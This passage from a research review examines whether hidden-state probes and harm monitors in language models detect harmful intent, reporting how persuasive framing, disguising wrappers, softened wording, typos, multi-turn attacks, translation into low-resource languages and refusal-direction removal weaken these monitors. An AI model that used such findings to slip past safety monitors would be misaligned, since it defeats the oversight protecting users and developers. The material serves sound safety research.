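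Schwarz tested five models, two of them with their refusal behaviour removed. For each model, Schwarz fitted a mean-difference direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, all stripped of their final punctuation, and set a threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts. Schwarz then applied both, unchanged, to a broad test (320 other AdvBench prompts against XSTest's 250 harmless ones) and to the pairs.

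| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (refusal removed) | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (refusal removed) | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
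| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The Llama probe caught every harmful request in the pairs, but only because it blocked almost every request in them, including the harmless ones. It blocked none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and the other four probes blocked at most 3. Those prompts mostly use dangerous words for innocent subjects, such as killing a Python process, whereas the harmless requests in the pairs are about dangerous subjects. The probes seem to respond much more to the subject than to what the sender wants to do.

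These probes, like Llorente-Saguer's, learned from commands, so the question form of most XSTest prompts may have helped them. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which they attribute to alarming words. If those probes had learned from harmful questions, the question form would also have raised the prompts' scores.

The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than its harmless partner, but no single threshold worked well across all the pairs. Suppose a harmful request about poisoning trees scores 9 and its harmless partner 8, while a harmful request about forging signatures scores 5 and its partner 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the forgery request also blocks the harmless question about trees. In this example, the difference in topic changes the score by 4 points,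 while the difference in harm changes it by only 1.

Choosing a new threshold therefore helps only a little. Schwarz set one using some of the 70 pairs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked. This average error was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other kinds of classifier fitted to the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts made a different type of mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. AUROC also fell by 0.165 to 0.344 in every model on the three other sets of pairs.

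The probes did better than text-only classifiers on the 70 pairs. Schwarz trained two such classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, one using words and the other using sequences of three to five characters. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, barely better than chance. The probes' AUROCs on the pairs were 0.701 to 0.860, so they must have learned something about harm that these classifiers could not get from spelling and vocabulary.

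The probes might still be detecting something fairly shallow. As in Kwon's experiment, the text-only classifiers could not recognise synonyms, so the probes may have outperformed them by recognising synonyms, without representing the purpose of the whole request.

### Training on matched pairs

Schwarz also tested whether a probe can learn to separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic when trained on such pairs. In three of the models, classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the others reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. They reached 0.930 to 0.982 when trained on the 70 pairs and applied unchanged to the sets of 120 and 217. The hidden states thus contain enough information to separate the pairs, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did not extract it.

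This success is weaker evidence that the probes respond to meaning than it appears. A word-based classifier trained on the same pairs reached an AUROC of 0.955, and the character-based one reached 0.954. Sentence embeddings from a small separate model capture synonyms, but a classifier using them did somewhat worse, at 0.908. In a secondary analysis of the same pairs, the hidden states gave no measurable improvement over text-only classifiers. Matching the topics therefore did not remove every difference in wording. For example, harmless requests may contain words such as "detect" or "review" more often.

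The pairs may have kept such differences because language models wrote them to a fixed recipe. Schwarz had another model check the results without seeing the labels or scores. It agreed with 94.2% of the labels on single requests. It judged that 92.9% of the pairs shared a topic, but only 72.1% had the same form of request. Removing the pairs with disputed labels hardly changed the AUROCs, so mislabelling doesn't explain why the original probes did badly.

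Matched pairs may not be essential. Schwarz assembled 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none of them taken from the pairs, and fitted a direction to about three quarters of them. Like Sadeghi and Becker's formula, the method gave less weight to whatever varies a lot within each group. In the example with full stops, this would reduce the weight on punctuation if some prompts in each group broke the pattern. On the 70 pairs, the new direction reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ordered every pair correctly.

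Thresholds remained a problem. Schwarz set them for this direction and a related method using the rest of the larger collection. On the 70 pairs, the thresholds caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. That is far better than the original probes, but on the other three sets the thresholds caught as few as 56% of the harmful requests. Schwarz also changed how the probe reads the hidden states and how the prompts are formatted, so the larger collection may not account for all of the improvement.

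Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, controlled for vocabulary differently, by training probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in harmful and harmless prompts. Each test used a type of prompt left out of the probe's training data, such as homonyms, together with its harmful counterparts. In four base models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, and beat it on every type of prompt. Balani and Panda's probes scored higher on XSTest, possibly because their training data included the same types of prompts as the test.

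The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a collection with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 that its creators' moderation process judged toxic. There the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier 0.640, so in one model the hidden states improved on the text by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos also set a threshold at which the probes caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but at that threshold they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Balancing the vocabulary in one collection thus helped the probes with that collection's kind of prompt, but much less with prompts that other people had written differently.

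### What the hidden states contain and what a probe extracts

Wang and colleagues asked three of their models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But these are the easy collections, and the models might also have judged by topic or phrasing. Testing them on the swapped prompts would have shown whether they did.

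Schwarz's pairs provide a harder test. When Qwen2.5-32B was shown both requests from a pair, it picked the harmful one in 144 of 151 pairs (95%), whichever came first. The ordinary probe ranked 93% of pairs correctly in the main set, so it also does well when it only has to compare two requests on the same topic. It struggles when it has to judge requests on different topics by one standard, as a filter must.

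Asking a question also makes the model do extra processing, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the judgement was already in the hidden states when the model finished reading the request. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding a short text after each prompt and then probing the hidden states. In a Llama model, a probe tested on collections left out of its training had an average AUROC of 0.898 without any added text. Adding a text that named the question of intent raised this to 0.936, and adding one that set up a choice between A and B without naming what to judge raised it to 0.934.

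The two texts differed much more in detection rate at 1% false alarms than in AUROC. The text that named intent gave a rate about 28 percentage points higher than the one that only offered a choice between A and B, which did worse than adding no text. A probe can therefore extract more when the added text prompts the model to work out whether a request is malicious, though most of the benefit doesn't show up in AUROC.

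The best evidence about what the hidden states already contain comes from the probes Schwarz trained on better data, because those models were given only the requests, with no question about harm. Their hidden states contained enough information to separate harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic, at least in English and in prompts written for research. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca pick up only part of this information, mixed with a much stronger signal of dangerous subject matter and of how one dataset phrases its requests. It is uncertain how much of the rest reflects meaning, since word counts alone could separate the same pairs almost as well.

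## What happens when the same request is reworded

Mishra and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when a request stays the same but its wording changes. This reverses the matched-pair design, which keeps the wording similar and changes what the sender asks for. They studied 15 open chat models of up to 32 billion parameters from four developers. They read harm scores from the hidden states in 38 ways, 19 at the last instruction token and 19 at the last template token.

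Their test set contains 2,248 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. The last column shows the share that the median model refused.

| Kind of rewriting | Label | Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording | Harmful | 662 | 65% |
| Persuasive framing | Harmful | 750 | 5% |
| Disguising wrapper | Harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Disguising wrapper | Harmless | 300 | 4% |
| Alarming words | Harmless | 236 | 4% |

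All the groups except the last come from existing collections. To make the last group, one language model changed a word or two in ordinary Alpaca instructions, and another checked that each request still meant the same thing and was still harmless.

Each rewritten request keeps the label of the original, and most of the harmful ones still seem recognisable as harmful. Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a text meets a written definition of harm, separated the harmful rewrites from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Its developer, TypeSafe, has not published Jev's training data, so Jev may have been trained on some of the requests.

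### Comparing models that disagree

Mishra and colleagues used another 1,048 prompts, 410 harmful and 638 harmless, to test whether a harm score reflects a model's judgement of a request or its plan to refuse. Any two models made different decisions on between 115 and 317 of these prompts.

For each pair of models, A and B, they kept only the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts A refused from those B refused, and let π_BA be the AUROC with which B's score separates B's refusals from A's. The disagreement statistic is

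$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose A refuses prompts 1 and 2, B refuses prompts 3 and 4, and both models score the four prompts 9, 5, 7 and 3, in that order. A's refused prompts score higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so π_AB is 0.75. B's refused prompts score higher in the other one, so π_BA is 0.25 and the statistic is 0. The statistic is 0 whenever the two models give the same scores, because each comparison that counts for one model counts against the other. If each model instead gave its highest scores to the prompts it refused, the statistic would be 1.

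For Latent Guard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, the median was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. The probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, a fairly direct measure of whether the model is about to refuse, reached 0.45. The models therefore largely share the earlier reading, while the later one depends much more on what each model is about to do.

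A second check gave a similar result. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard's score at the last instruction token separated those the model refused from those it answered with an AUROC of 0.71. But blatant requests look more harmful and also get refused more often, so this result alone does not show that the score contains the decision. A word-based classifier with no access to the model reached 0.62. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared only prompts that the same share of other models had refused. The AUROC fell to 0.59 at the last instruction token but was still 0.76 at the last template token.

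The earlier reading still partly reflects the model's decision to refuse. In 6 of the 15 models, mostly ones that refuse a lot, it gave higher scores to the harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, so a monitor based on it would repeat some of those mistakes.

These results support the division that Zhao and colleagues proposed, but not the observation that led them to it. They had found that chat models refuse much less often without the template tokens. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, refusals fell because the models replied incoherently, not because they gave harmful help. In Llama-3-8B, removing the tokens raised the number of harmful requests counted as accepted from 39 to 226, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%. The model complied with about 34 requests with the tokens and about 23 without them.

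The later reading can predict a model's behaviour very well. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the final token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would be unsafe, using labels from other language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.983, and 0.973 on harmful requests alone. A probe that detected only whether a request was harmful could not achieve the second result, so this one must also pick up something about how the model will respond.

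A score can have a disagreement statistic near 0 without reflecting harm. A program that counts alarming words would get exactly 0, because it gives a prompt the same score whichever model will answer it. A score that reflects a plan to refuse would also get 0 if all the models shared that plan. The statistic helps to separate harm from refusal, but only a test on reworded requests can show whether the models' shared reading of a request depends on its wording.

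### How well harm scores survive rewording

On familiar kinds of prompts, every method based on hidden states had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but on the reworded requests, Latent Guard's median AUROC was 0.62. A classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.75 and beat Latent Guard in every model.

The comparison was uneven because the word-based classifier learned from 2,000 examples per class, while Latent Guard, as published, used 100. But when Mishra and colleagues gave Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples per class, its AUROC was still only 0.65.

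A linear probe trained on those examples did much better, with an AUROC of 0.809 at the last instruction token. Both methods use the same hidden states, but Latent Guard compares each request with the average harmful and harmless examples and combines the results from all layers, while the probe uses one layer and learns how much weight to give each coordinate. In a test that changed one thing at a time, using the mean-difference direction at a single layer raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.741, and learning the weights raised it further to 0.806.

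Much of Latent Guard's failure therefore comes from how it uses the hidden states, not from a lack of information in them. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the mean difference, so the direction along which typical harmful and harmless prompts differ most is a poor guide to the one that best survives rewording.

The probe did only slightly better than a text-only classifier, which was trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples and had a median AUROC of 0.794. The probe was clearly better in three models and clearly worse in one. With 500 examples of each class, the embedding classifier scored 0.80, while the best method based on hidden states scored 0.77. When Mishra and colleagues replaced both linear classifiers with small neural networks, the two performed almost equally well.

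The embeddings come from a separate model, so most of the probe's success on the reworded requests could come from the information about topic and meaning that any good sentence representation contains. That success doesn't require a special concept of harm inside the chat model.

Hidden states had a larger advantage in *Latent Safety Probes*. When Li and colleagues applied probes unchanged to requests from an outside source, the probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier. This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than vocabulary. But a word-based classifier was the weakest text-only method in Mishra and colleagues' tests, so sentence embeddings might have narrowed the gap.

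A weak comparison can make almost any probe look good. In another test by Li and colleagues, probes beat a detector that looked for refusal phrases in the replies by an average of 0.39 AUROC. Their best probes beat a combination of three safety classifiers by 0.08 and the best single classifier by only 0.02. Li and colleagues picked the best probes and the best classifier after seeing the results, so the 0.02 lead is particularly uncertain.

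### Plain rewording and persuasive framing

Some kinds of rewriting have a much larger effect than others, which averages over all the reworded requests don't show. For each kind, Mishra and colleagues measured the drop in AUROC from the original requests to their rewritten versions, using the same ordinary prompts as the other class both times.

Plain rewording had a limited effect on Latent Guard. It lowered the AUROC by 0.08 with 100 training examples of each class, and by 0.02 with 2,000. With enough examples, a detector can apparently learn to ignore this kind of variation.

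Persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and more training data did not solve the problem. The linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class had no such loss. On framed requests, its AUROC was also 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, with a clear advantage in all 15 models.

This is the best evidence in the study that hidden states contain information about harm that ordinary sentence embeddings miss. This is possibly because an embedding represents the whole text, including the respectable reasons given for the request, while a chat model has to identify the task. The probe could then depend more on the task than on the reasons. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

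Chua and colleagues found a weaker harm signal after rewording, but this too may be because they used a mean-difference direction rather than because information was lost.

Latent Guard also did badly on requests in disguising wrappers. With its published threshold, it missed 80% of the wrapped harmful requests in Qwen3-32B and flagged 3% of the wrapped harmless ones. In Gemma-3-12B it missed only 11% of the harmful requests, but it also flagged 79% of the harmless ones, so the miss rate alone would overstate how well it worked.

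The share of harmful requests missed plus the share of harmless requests flagged was 0.90 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen. Random guessing gives a sum of 1, no matter how many requests it flags. The sum was at least 0.78 in every model, so Latent Guard never did much better than guessing on these requests. The sum for Llama Guard 3, the separate safety classifier, was 0.50.

### Catching requests that the model answers

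To measure what a monitor adds to a model's own refusals, Mishra and colleagues treated those refusals as a detector. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded requests and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For every other detector, they set the threshold so that it flagged harmless requests at the same rate as the model refused them, then counted the harmful requests it caught.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
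|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 0.779 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Word-based classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 66.8% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model's own refusals when it used the last instruction token, the position its designers chose. Moving it to the last template token nearly doubled the share it caught, to 44%. The improvement over refusal was clear in 12 of the 15 models, with a median of 7 percentage points. (This is smaller than the 12-point gap in the table because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians.)

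But the later reading also contains information about what each model is about to do, and the gain seems to come from that information. Detectors built to find a refusal direction did about as well at the same position, catching 40% to 45%. A linear probe trained there got worse with more examples of harm. With 100 examples of each class, it caught 8 percentage points more than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Its disagreement statistic also fell from 0.25 to 0.12, so the probe improved on the model's refusals only while it depended on the model's decision.

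The same pattern held for all 38 methods. Those with a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than refusal did. The rest had statistics of 0.18 or less, and none was clearly better than refusal overall.

A score that reflects how close a model is to refusing can detect harmful requests better than the refusals themselves, because a model can come close to refusing and still answer. If it gives a vague, cautious reply, that counts as an answer, but the score just before the reply may still be high. A typical model refuses 32 of every 100 harmful requests and answers the other 68. The later version of Latent Guard misses about 2 of the 32 but flags about 12 of the 68.

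Many of those 68 answers are not really harmful, which makes the gain less impressive. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Among replies to harmful requests, a sample of 135 without any listed phrase included only 13 that gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The detector may therefore be catching refusals that the list missed. Better labels would also raise the share of harmful requests counted as refused, so the earlier reading would probably compare even less favourably.

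The string matching also affected the disagreement test. For two of the 15 models, most of the labels Mishra and colleagues checked on disputed prompts were wrong. They left both models out of the median, which still covered 78 pairs.

For some kinds of request, some detectors caught more harmful requests than the models refused. Models refused only 5% of harmful requests with persuasive framing, while most methods based on hidden states caught more, up to 26% at the last instruction token. With plain rewording, models refused 65%, and most methods at that position caught 30% to 62%. The overall result therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test, and a developer mainly worried about persuasion might still benefit from a probe.

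The choice of harmless requests used to set the threshold matters just as much. When Mishra and colleagues used only harmless requests with alarming words, the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples caught 47 percentage points more than refusal did. A small neural network on sentence embeddings caught only 3 points more, so the probe used information that the embeddings did not provide. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in disguising wrappers, while the models had refused only 4% of them.

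A threshold based on ordinary prompts makes the linear probe look better than it is. With a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts, the probe caught 72% of the persuasively framed harmful requests that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests. Zhao and colleagues reported a similar detection rate of 75% for persuasive requests in Qwen2, in a test without harmless requests.

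Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine information from many tokens, such as Llorente-Saguer's, or any closed commercial chat model. Their thresholds are also imprecise, since 4.5% of the harmless requests is only about 24 requests. The results therefore rule out an easy advantage for simple probes at two positions, but a better method of reading the same hidden states might still have an advantage.

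### Saying the same thing less openly

Karne varied only how openly the wording states the harm. The study has 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 of these three-version sets. One judged that 97% kept the same request throughout, and the other judged that all of them did.

Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, complied at least once in eight attempts with 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For these requests, the harm score at the last instruction token was lower in the softer form by an average of 3.8 standard deviations of the scores for ordinary harmless prompts.

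To check that the softer versions were still harmful, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests. For 86% of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Since softer wording still led to harmful help, most of these requests should have kept a high score.

A language model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, whereas about half of the blunt ones were original prompts, so part of the fall may reflect that model's style. But the harm scores also varied among the indirect requests. Those that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts, and those it answered averaged 1.2. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate was 2.1.

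A version of Latent Guard built for this study caught 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those it answered. Its AUROC on all the indirect requests was still 0.83. A linear probe had a higher AUROC, 0.91, but caught only 21% of the answered requests.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, gives causal evidence that directness by itself affects whether a request is flagged. Karne calculated the average change in the classifier's hidden states from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added it to the hidden states of indirect requests without changing their text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding the average change calculated from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while random changes of equal size had no effect. The classifier therefore treats bluntness as evidence of harm, even when the added change comes from harmless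 requests. The experiment did not alter Gemma's hidden states, so it is unknown whether Gemma's own harm score works the same way.

### Ordinary typing errors

Even changes that leave the wording almost intact can make a probe catch fewer malicious messages. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious from ordinary messages, using the token that ends the user's message. They then introduced common mistakes in spelling, punctuation and capitalisation, changing 3.3 characters per message on average. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

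In three models, a typing error rotated the hidden state at the affected token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, but about 10 tokens later the effect was less than 15% as large. Typing errors near the end of a message are therefore the most harmful to a probe that reads only the last token.

David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and trained a probe to read the hidden state there. This reduced the loss in detection from 12.0 to 0.6 percentage points. The model still had the information, but the typing errors interfered at the position where the original probe read it. Averaging the hidden states of the last 16 tokens also worked well against errors near the end of the message, with a loss of 0.9 points, but the loss was 4.5 points when every second word had an error.

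### Requests spread over several messages

A sender can also pursue a harmful goal gradually, through messages that each seem harmless. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used three automated methods to generate conversations with harmful goals, and compared these conversations with others about harmless goals. They fitted harm directions to one set of 200 goals, half harmful, and tested the directions on 100 other goals.

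Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on. A good detector should show some of this improvement, because the first messages may not contain enough information to reveal the goal. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages may also state the goal more openly.

The AUROC was highest when the model received the whole conversation and generally lower when it received only the latest message, so the harm signal depends partly on earlier messages. Putting the whole conversation into a single message also tended to lower the AUROC, which suggests that the signal can depend on how the same content is divided into turns.

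The three methods of generating conversations produced different harm directions, with low to moderate cosine similarities. A direction from one method partly worked on conversations from another, but it usually worked best on conversations from its own method. The harm directions were all only weakly related to the directions that separated successful attempts from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez take this as evidence that such conversations do not succeed by hiding the harm from the model. In their view, the model represents the harm more and more clearly but does not act on it.

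The harmful conversations followed a strategy for getting past the model's safety training, while the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues. A direction that separates them could therefore reflect the strategy rather than the harm, which would also explain why each method had a somewhat different direction. Researchers could test this by using the same methods to pursue harmless goals, much as Mishra and colleagues put harmless requests in the same wrappers as harmful ones.

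## Whether the representation survives translation

Translating a request changes more of its wording than paraphrasing does. In French, "How do I kill my neighbour's apple tree?" becomes "Comment tuer le pommier de mon voisin ?", which has no word in common with the original. Amharic also uses a different script. A classifier that has learned English trigger words will find almost none of them in either language. If a probe fitted to English prompts still works on the translations, it must rely on something the model has computed from the words.

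Translation doesn't remove every shortcut. A translated request keeps its topic and usually its form, so a probe that has learned to distinguish questions from commands in English may do the same in French.

The test also assumes that the translation makes the same request as the original. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a language model to judge translations of 296 HarmBench requests. Harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of the translations into lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A stricter filter, which also required the full meaning to survive, kept only 202 of the 296 Igbo translations.

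Finally, the model has to understand the language. If it can't read Igbo, a low harm score for an Igbo request isn't evidence of how the model represents harm.

### Refusal directions in other languages

The first results were about refusal. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in 13 other languages. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who swapped harmful content for harmless.) Wang, Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

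Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, usually raising the share answered to 90% or more. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. The exception was Yoruba, where three models already answered 57% to 83% of harmful requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered the share answered in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, while the share in most other languages fell to zero.

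Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Language | Unchanged model | English refusal direction removed | English refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
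| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The Bashkir and Tajik figures could rise only a little because they were already so high. Ivanova therefore divides each rise by the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

For the English direction in Bashkir, this gives (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.81, so the direction has a large effect there too. Removing the Bashkir direction, however, hardly changed the model's behaviour in English. In Bashkir itself, it lowered the share of harmful requests answered to 72%, although removing a refusal direction should raise that share.

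The Belarusian direction aligned closely with the English one. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the directions, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. But the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one between layers 35 and 40, so a comparison at one layer can miss a similarity at other layers. Ivanova tested only one model and relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, which helps least with Bashkir.

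A shared refusal direction doesn't require a shared representation of harm, because a model could recognise harm separately in each language and still refuse through one common mechanism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a step after the model identifies harm.

They suggest that models fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages because harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together. The silhouette score they use to measure this compares each prompt's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. It is 1 for perfectly separated groups and 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. But the model answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 83% in Yoruba, so poor separation alone can't explain the difference.

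### Harm that is readable but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured harm and refusal separately in 23 languages. They extended the same translated collection and grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models still refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they were not just refusing at random.

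Aziz and colleagues computed one harm direction from the ten high-resource languages and applied it to the other languages. Most AUROCs were above 0.85, including in languages where the models rarely refused, so the direction can't just be detecting refusals.

Their main explanation is that scores in low-resource languages are lower overall. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 9 and harmless ones about 3. In Khmer, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. The AUROC can be perfect in both languages, but the model refuses none of the harmful Khmer requests.

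If this is right, a classifier should need only a new threshold for each language. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved classification. Aziz and colleagues then used 32 of each to calibrate a classifier that controls when to add the harm direction and when to remove it. Refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

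The reasons harmful requests still got through differed between models. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these requests harmless, which a better threshold might fix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse them even with the harm direction added. For Amharic in Qwen, requests that were flagged but not refused made up 52% of all harmful requests.

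Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less transfer in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected their translations. They computed the difference r between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts in each language, and measured how much of the English difference remained:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

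A value of 1 means that translated harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as the English prompts are. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. The value was below 0.09 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of those 11. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.27.

A low but positive share fits the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues describe, but a negative share contradicts their finding that harm is readable in every language. The studies used different prompts and layers, and Oppong and colleagues computed their direction from English alone, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. Native speakers also reported that the models often repeated prompts, switched language or produced garbled text. Some of the harm signal may therefore have been lost because the models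 understood the language poorly.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, and these looked nothing like the harmful ones. Balani and Panda argue that this difference makes the harm signal look more robust than it is. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them unchanged to translations into nine languages, first with AdvBench and Alpaca, where the negatives are easy, and then with XSTest, where they are hard. The table gives the AUROCs.

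| Language | Resource level | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
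| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, switching to hard negatives lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. Changing the threshold for a language can't reverse these drops, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. In Amharic, the probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap almost completely, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.496 to 0.601, includes the chance level of 0.5.

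Poor translation could have the same effect. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many short character sequences the back-translations shared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same score, but their losses in Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Resource level still predicted the loss after adjustment for translation quality.

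This control is weaker than it looks because many XSTest pairs differ by only a few words. For example, "kill" is harmless in "kill time" and harmful in "kill a person", and a clumsy translation could lose the idiom. One wrong word could change whether a prompt is harmful while barely affecting an average over all its characters.

Tokenisation is another possible cause. Qwen uses about 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. Languages that took more tokens tended to lose more AUROC, though in Qwen the correlation was not statistically significant. When Balani and Panda accounted for both token counts and translation quality, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect in either model. Token counts can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen uses just over five tokens per English word in both Hindi and Amharic, but Hindi lost 0.069 AUROC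 and Amharic lost 0.416. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

### Problems with the test itself

Balani and Panda misdescribe XSTest. They say that their 200 harmful prompts are its contrast set, which they call safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. According to Röttger and colleagues, the contrast set contains the unsafe prompts. Judging by the numbers, Balani and Panda appear to have used the correct labels and made the mistake only in the description.

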